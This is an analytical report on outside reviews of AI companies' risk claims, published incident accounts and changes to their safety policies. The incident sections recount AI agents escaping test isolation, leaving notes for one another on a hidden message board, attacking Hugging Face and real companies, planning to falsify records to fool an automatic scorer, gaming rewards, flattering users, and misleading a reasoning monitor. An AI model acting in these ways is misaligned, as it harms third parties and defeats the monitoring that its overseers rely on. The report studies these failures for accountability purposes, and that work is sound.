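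In this case Anthropic's private judgement was quite close to METR's. Its public statement was consistent with its best guess but left out the doubt expressed in the private report. That made the statement overprecise right next to a threshold, where the doubt mattered most. A reader could not have told from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. The company may have wanted to protect confidential figures or to avoid the attention that a crossed threshold would bring, but the wording alone is not enough to tell which.

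### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The internal data came from a larger investigation that METR published on the same day. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their time added up to about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and studied records of computing power, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models, but did not ask to try those models.

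Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on the earlier rate. If ten points a year was unusually slow and the normal rate was 13, 19 points is only about 1.5 times the normal rate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 might have been unusually slow. When it included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. It offered two explanations: the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

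Anthropic's own most recent figure was close to METR's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

After considering all the evidence, including interviews and data METR could not publish, most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

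That 80% complicates the comparison with Anthropic's public statement. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the statement compared the pace of work with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If progress has doubled, from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the increase, the company would be at 1.2 without AI. AI is then multiplying its progress by about 1.7, which is less than two. If progress has tripled, the same calculation gives about 2.1. METR's figures therefore show that Anthropic had too little evidence to rule out a twofold effect, but they do not prove that the August statement was false. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who thought, after reading the investigation, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

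The company's staff gave much larger numbers. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR gave the polls very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and individual productivity differs from the productivity of the whole company.

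A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. Suppose a new model takes 11 months to build, with six months of staff work and five of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast, it takes half a month, and the whole project takes five and a half months, half as long as before. A sixfold gain would have cut the project to six months, so doubling that gain saves only another half a month.

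But the polls may also be exaggerated. In its spring 2026 survey of tech workers, METR looked at some respondents' public work and thought the highest estimates of gains from AI were probably too high. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group it studied, and it suspected that this was because they knew how badly people had judged such gains before. If so, knowing about past errors may make people more cautious in their own estimates, though that does not prove the cautious estimates are right.

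METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it was not confident in this finding.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR could say only that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. Its conclusions did depend on redacted material, and METR wrote that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In the 2025 review, METR had found the redactions small and reasonable.

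The public can therefore check METR's conclusion against the 1.9, but not against the hidden data on algorithms and bottlenecks, which METR relied on more. METR said this left readers relying on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with all the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so a second group of outsiders might well have reached a different figure.

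Anthropic also cancelled one check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to verify how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The cancellation is unfortunate because the result would have been evidence about the company's strategy as well as its models. A company that justifies being at the frontier by the safety work it can do there should want people to know how much of its computing power goes to that work.

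Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the executive in charge of its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to state exactly (text carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. He did not respond to the criticism of the August report.

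His argument about the roadmap is serious. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know more about their rivals' capabilities take greater risks, and revealing how to speed up research could be even worse. But the argument only justifies keeping the details from competitors. A second independent reviewer or a government could still read them in confidence. The redactions also conveniently protect the commercial position of Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

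### Evidence on OpenAI, Google and Meta

Outsiders have published much less about how other companies' risk claims hold up. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. It could not take them back if they proved dangerous, so it first tested how much harm someone could do by training them further. METR reviewed the method and made recommendations. Its list of publications shows that it released a summary that October, along with OpenAI's follow-up. Such advice can improve a test, but it is not a judgment on whether the company drew the right conclusion from the results.

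In the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to go along with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions instead of risking a mistake. A rival has a motive to look hard for faults, and its tests may catch problems that the developer's own tests were not built to find. But each company knew the other would soon publish results on its models, which may have encouraged politeness. The companies also tested only how the models behaved, not each other's estimates of the overall risk.

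The broadest comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents inside a company run without its permission or control. METR asked what harmful things the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

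The four companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their secrets METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement. Except where METR noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Separate tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses at both companies. However, METR judged in June that it would be very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool Anthropic's system.

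The *Frontier Risk Report* shows that rival companies will accept the same outside assessor at the same time. But METR made its own assessment of the risk instead of reviewing the companies' assessments, so the report is poor evidence of how accurately Google, Meta or OpenAI judge themselves. The main source for that kind of evidence is still METR's reviews of Anthropic.

### How much the reviews can prove

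| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's finding | Direction of the gap | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees, but some reasoning may be overconfident | Too sure of its reasons | Corrected its account of training pressure and revised the report |
| March 2026 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Agrees, but several supporting claims are weak | Too sure of its reasons | Produced a revised version |
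| May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Agrees because of other evidence; the report's own evidence is inadequate | Too sure for the evidence it gave | Planned a revision |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Agrees, but questions the method | None on the rating | Made no redactions |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research; speed-up below two | Agrees on the risk, but the public report understates the acceleration | Public claim too low | Promised its own analysis of the speed-up |

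The five agreements are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the reviews were not independent of one another. METR carried out all five, using evidence that came largely from the company under review. Two concerned Opus 4.6 and two concerned the same August report. The early ratings were also relatively easy to get right, because METR could rely on the models' limited abilities whenever it doubted Anthropic's evidence about what the models intended. That reassurance weakens as models improve. If a future model is capable of serious sabotage, the case for its safety will have to depend on the parts of the argument that METR found weakest.

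Every gap in the table favours the company, which claimed more confidence or less acceleration than METR thought justified. This is partly because reviewers of a safety argument look for holes in it and are unlikely to object that the company has been too modest. Anthropic also raised its own misalignment rating in August before METR had reviewed it. The reviews suggest that Anthropic's reasoning tends to be overconfident, but they do not show that its risk estimates are too low.

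These cases also don't show that Anthropic is worse than its competitors at assessing its own risks. Its mistakes are public because it let outsiders look for them, and a company that refused would have no such mistakes on record. If anything, the known cases may make the industry as a whole look better than it is, because companies that expect a review to go badly are less likely to agree to one.

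METR has its own weaknesses. Its staff were surprised by the acceleration at Anthropic. METR takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. It believes that neither exposed sensitive information, but they help explain why a company might hesitate to share its secrets.

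Reviewers can also find mistakes only in the areas they examine. METR's five reviews dealt with sabotage, misalignment and automated research. The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in some of Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons. That gap was outside the scope of all five reviews.

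## Incidents that internal testing had not prevented

An incident can expose a mistake that nobody thought to look for. If the company publishes an honest account, outsiders can learn what it believed before it knew the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic have published such accounts of four failures, and in each case the company had relied on a test or safeguard that did not work as expected.

### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

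On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by talking to it said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

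OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for excessive agreeableness, because people tend to like an assistant that agrees with them. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made it more agreeable. OpenAI then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result, so the trial had the same weakness as the training.

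After watching early use for two days, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

An outsider who read only OpenAI's test results would probably have approved the update too. Talking to the model for an afternoon might have revealed the problem, but OpenAI's own testers had already sensed it and the company overruled them. The quick reversal partly supports OpenAI's strategy of gradual release, since real use revealed what the tests had missed. But users bore the risk, and OpenAI had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

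### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The test used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another.

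OpenAI had received several warnings. According to its technical report, agents in training began leaving one another notes in an internal store of software packages in May. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

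The next day agents found a new way to leave notes. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also used an account and an application belonging to other organisations' customers, and later broke into more of OpenAI's own research network.

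The decision to resume in July is harder to defend than the decision to continue in June. A hacking test is likely to set off security alarms, so the alarm in June may have looked routine. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to download software from. It fixed the known flaws, but its agents were good at finding new ones. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered, although staff had found it about a week earlier.

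OpenAI also had a tool that might have stopped the attack, but had not used it in the tests. In some of its products, a second model reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. This reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July without knowing which language model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. An alarm about separate activity on OpenAI's network on 19 July led the company to discover its role in the break-in a day later, and it disclosed this on 21 July. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its role so quickly, though it would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

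OpenAI shut down the research model and others derived from it, restricted the test environment's network access and expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. A review before release would not have caught the problem, because OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. An embedded evaluator who saw the findings of 5 July would have had good reason to object to restarting the tests, but would also have needed the power to delay them, or access to someone with that power, to make a difference.

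### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The investigators had planned a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices, where they received about 285 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more records, about 1,300 in total, which led them to revise their report substantially.

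The outsiders' explanation of the attack differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, within hours of setting up the message board. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers they had obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check. In the reasoning that METR examined, agents who discussed falsifying their records always meant to fool the scorer, never a person.

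OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events, one of which was the presence of impossible tasks. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The scale of the attack was new, but much of the behaviour behind it had appeared before. OpenAI says that in May, during unrelated training, tasks that agents could not complete had also led them to try to get around the controls. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least that month.

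METR could not investigate how OpenAI had handled those signs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's response. METR's report therefore explains what the agents did, but only OpenAI's gives an inside account of why people failed to stop them, which matters more for judging the company. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt. METR describes the prompt in general terms and says it made clear that agents should use only one specified weakness in each target.

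The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse most of it. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule that out. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators had affected some editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

### Claude's intrusions during tests

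OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. Within a day, it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude's prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access. The tests were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that had built them. One model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available.

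Anthropic had evidence of these intrusions long before it looked at it. The first dated from April, and the written reasoning of all three models included the possibility that their targets might be real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test records, and that the main gap in its security work that spring was in tests run by third parties.

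An outside inspector, or Anthropic itself, could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test. Irregular was an outsider but had made the same mistake as Anthropic, so bringing in another organisation helps only if somebody has the job of checking. Outside evaluators can also cause incidents. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking test. In ten of 122 runs, the models took unauthorised action against real targets, ai.rud.is reported.

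Anthropic deserves considerable credit for this disclosure. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything, so the public might never have found out. But Anthropic looked only after a rival's incident, and Mowshowitz asked why anyone should trust the company to notice a more serious problem. He overstated his case by treating all 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed as having had open internet access, when Anthropic had selected them because access was possible.

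Anthropic's first account was also too favourable to the company. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a letter published by his office whether Anthropic could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic's automated search had missed some of the records, and in August the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, while collecting material for a METR investigation. Preparing for the outside investigation had therefore uncovered a case that Anthropic's own search had not. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

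In July Anthropic had also said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. When researchers replayed parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, but in most replays that model carried on.

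Anthropic says it reached its first conclusions in a hurry because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Quick disclosure was valuable because the victims needed to know and other companies could check for the same fault. But Anthropic could have published the facts in July without yet giving a cause.

By then, the company's leaders were among those calling for the industry to slow down. The company introduced a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen. It also asked outside testers to verify that each test environment is sealed and to tell the model what is off limits. One of its other new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor.

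### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic first released models with biological-weapons filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about. The gap fell outside METR's reviews and involved no misbehaviour by a model.

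A setting meant only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking requests and from logging the ones they would have blocked, so Anthropic had no log in which it could have noticed suspicious requests. In February 2026, with the filters still off, it published a risk report that did not consider the possible danger from these platforms.

Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

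An outside inspector could have caught this with little effort by sending a forbidden question through every route into the models and seeing which ones returned an answer. The inspector might also have caught it by asking why people whose job was to provoke harmful answers never appeared in the filter's records. But a reviewer who worked only from the February report would probably have missed the gap, because the report left out the platforms.

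Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and corrected its February rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, raising it from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that similar failures were more likely than it had thought. A well-calibrated company should respond this way, because an unexpected gap in one safeguard is evidence about how well the company understands its other safeguards.

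### Hindsight and missing cases

Once people know how an incident ended, the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Suppose testers feel uneasy about ten updates, and nine turn out to be harmless. After the tenth, their unease will look like an obvious warning, but a company that had acted on it every time would have held back nine harmless updates. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about earlier versions, so outsiders cannot tell how careless it was to overrule them. A company could settle such questions by recording each warning when it arises and the decision staff made, then later comparing the harmless cases with the harmful ones.

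Incident reports also leave out the failures that a company prevented, so it gets no credit for them. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model after noticing that it was learning to game its rewards. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. To see what such faults can do, researchers trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations it broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. None of the publicly available Claude models they tested behaved as badly, which suggests that Anthropic's checks prevented something serious.

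Other failures go unreported because nobody finds them. The August risk report describes an employee's AI agent that started other agents outside Anthropic's monitoring. The company found out only because one of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and it might have missed something less conspicuous.

The number of incidents a company reports is a poor guide to how safe it is. If one company has 10 serious failures and finds 8, while another has 40 and finds 4, the second will appear twice as safe despite having four times as many failures.

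## Safety commitments changed under competition

AI companies have also changed some of the rules they set for themselves. A change may correct a mistake, or it may let a company carry on when the old rule would have made it stop. To tell which, it helps to know whether the company announced the change before its models reached the relevant threshold, whether it had learned something new about the danger or only about its rivals, and whether it has ever made its rules stricter. The answers give some idea of whether a new company, with no earlier promise to get out of, would have chosen the same rule.

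### Anthropic's promise to define the next safety level

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic thought it was too early to specify ASL-4, but promised to define it and develop tests for its warning signs before training its first ASL-3 model. Staff would therefore have to write the rules before they had a finished model waiting for release.

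Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Seven weeks later it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that day that ASL-4 was still undefined. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. The version then in force set one threshold at the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and another at the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. Anthropic could use these thresholds to judge that Opus 4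 fell short of ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it once promised. It also left the ASL-4 safeguards to a later update, so outsiders could not tell what the company would have to do if its next model crossed a threshold.

Anthropic made the change before releasing Opus 4, though the model's development was probably well advanced by then. It gave a reason related to the policy's design and cited neither new evidence about the danger nor pressure from rivals. The change was easy to miss because the summary on Anthropic's website included only the replacement commitment, although the policy's changelog recorded the dropped promise.

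Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle a model's weights. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to trick the public version into helping them. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some staff had understood the standard to cover such insiders, and he thought protecting against them was unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but a company that relaxes a rule partly because it cannot meet it in time should say so.

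### The end of the pledge to pause

The 2023 policy also contained a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind, and to manage the company's finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic advertised this promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it from the third version. The wording changed in stages:

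| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | It will "restrict model deployment and further scaling", but may use interim measures first | It sets public safety goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| A rival is less careful | Another company's dangerous model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a risk | "We might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Of its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
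| Safeguards for the next level | Anthropic will "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Details will follow "in a future update" | No fixed list of controls, which Anthropic now considers "overly rigid" |

Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. If every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. The promise therefore applies when waiting would put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, but not when a competitor at the same level can't make a strong case for safety.

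In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. If it goes ahead with dangerous models partly because rivals pose the same danger, it has to explain how its precautions compare with theirs. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the risk report, whereas normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

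Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high either. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

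Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

When Anthropic changed the rule, it judged that no model had yet triggered a pause, but it could foresee one doing so. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research. Reaching the lower threshold would not have required a pause if Anthropic's ASL-3 security was in place, but reaching the higher one probably would have. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching either the higher threshold or the ASL-4 threshold for weapons within two years.

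The company had learned that the danger was hard to measure, but not that it was small. Its argument about rivals was also partly a prediction. It worried that careless developers would set the pace of development if a careful one paused, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

### The case for revising the promises

Karnofsky makes the most detailed case for the change. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he says he always expected to revise the first ones. The idea of an exception for rivals predates Anthropic's 2026 change, since METR's original proposal already included one. Under that proposal, a company could continue its work if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

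But Anthropic's first policy was stricter than that proposal. Anthropic could loosen it substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to stop.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the company would then have had to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to judge that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. The same motive led some bank lenders to resist downgrading their borrowers.

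The admission supports both sides. Without the penalty, staff may find it easier to report a danger honestly. But people also have more reason to doubt the findings Anthropic made while the penalty was in force, and an honest report is less useful if no one has to act on it.

Karnofsky also argues that stopping alone would achieve little, because some companies close to the frontier would use the pause to catch up, and the public might think Anthropic was raising a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous. Gan's model gives this some support, since one company's restraint only partly slows its rivals. But the argument is strongest against an open-ended pause. Anthropic could instead have promised to stop for a fixed period, perhaps three months, while it tried to resolve an ambiguous result. That would have limited how much ground it lost to rivals and kept some of the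 pressure to finish safeguards on time.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to requests for help with biological and chemical weapons without pressure from something like the old policy. He hopes that public goals and the embarrassment of missing them will work as well, but he is not confident.

He also considered keeping the old promise and invoking an exception only when the company needed it. He rejected this partly because the old rules were distorting daily work and partly because he expected nobody to react when Anthropic invoked it. A last-minute change would also have sent rivals a worse signal. He is right about the timing, because a company that expects to break a promise should say so while its staff, governments and the public can still respond.

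GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, took a similar view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If the promise was never realistic, though, Anthropic had offered false reassurance for more than two years. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, two critics of policies like Anthropic's, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard them once they became inconvenient. Gallagher reports the prediction in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the work of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

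### Where Anthropic has tightened its policy

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its rules. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research. It also began to require a positive argument that each model was well below the thresholds, so a lack of evidence would no longer count in the model's favour. In the same update it doubled the interval between some tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. That may be true, but Anthropic had also just missed the three-month deadline for one round of tests by three days.

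The changes since February 2026 are mixed. In May Anthropic revised its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The new threshold covers weapons that could do about as much harm as COVID-19, whereas the old one required damage far beyond that. But a model now meets the threshold only if it can replace the work of a world-leading specialist, while before it only had to give significant help. Anthropic has since had to disclose, at a high level, when it removes material from a public risk report. In July it stopped promising to show the complete report to all staff with regular security clearance and instead promised to show it to at least 200 employees.

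The July update also narrowed the threshold for automated research. A model no longer crosses it if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays steady or slows down. Anthropic argued that the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. METR later found it plausible that the models Anthropic had a week after the revision had already crossed the threshold. The new exception would not have changed that finding, since METR had measured a rise in the overall pace. Still, when a company redefines a threshold that its models are close to, outsiders have reason to suspect its motives, whether or not the new definition is better.

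### OpenAI's exception for rivals

OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The second version sets out two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

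The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two lower risk levels that the second version dropped. It also treated unknown dangers as a separate category, as the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out. Under the second version, OpenAI would have to revise the framework after discovering such dangers. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had made its testing for political disinformation voluntary.

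The most disputed addition concerned competitors. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the overall danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

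OpenAI published this exception before using it, and the promise of a public announcement is valuable. But only a rival's behaviour can trigger it, and a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's model safer. The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it looks. If five companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each can argue that its own contribution makes little difference, although together they have added about five points. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar exception with the same weakness.

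### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. Critics argued that the framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning protection against harmful actions by the model itself as well as by its users. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote near the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

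OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. That distinction is reasonable, because a model that needs constant direction has less opportunity to carry out an attack of its own. But OpenAI was relying on its model lacking this independence, and it said it had no robust way to test for it.

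Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of the 2025 rewrite, supports their reading. It described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, and its writer had no stake in whether GPT-5.3-Codex could be released.

The timing was worse in this case than in any of Anthropic's changes. OpenAI explained the narrower meaning only after it had rated a model as reaching the threshold, and it cited no new evidence that the danger was smaller. OpenAI may have intended that meaning from the start, but if so, it could have corrected the wording at any time in the previous ten months.

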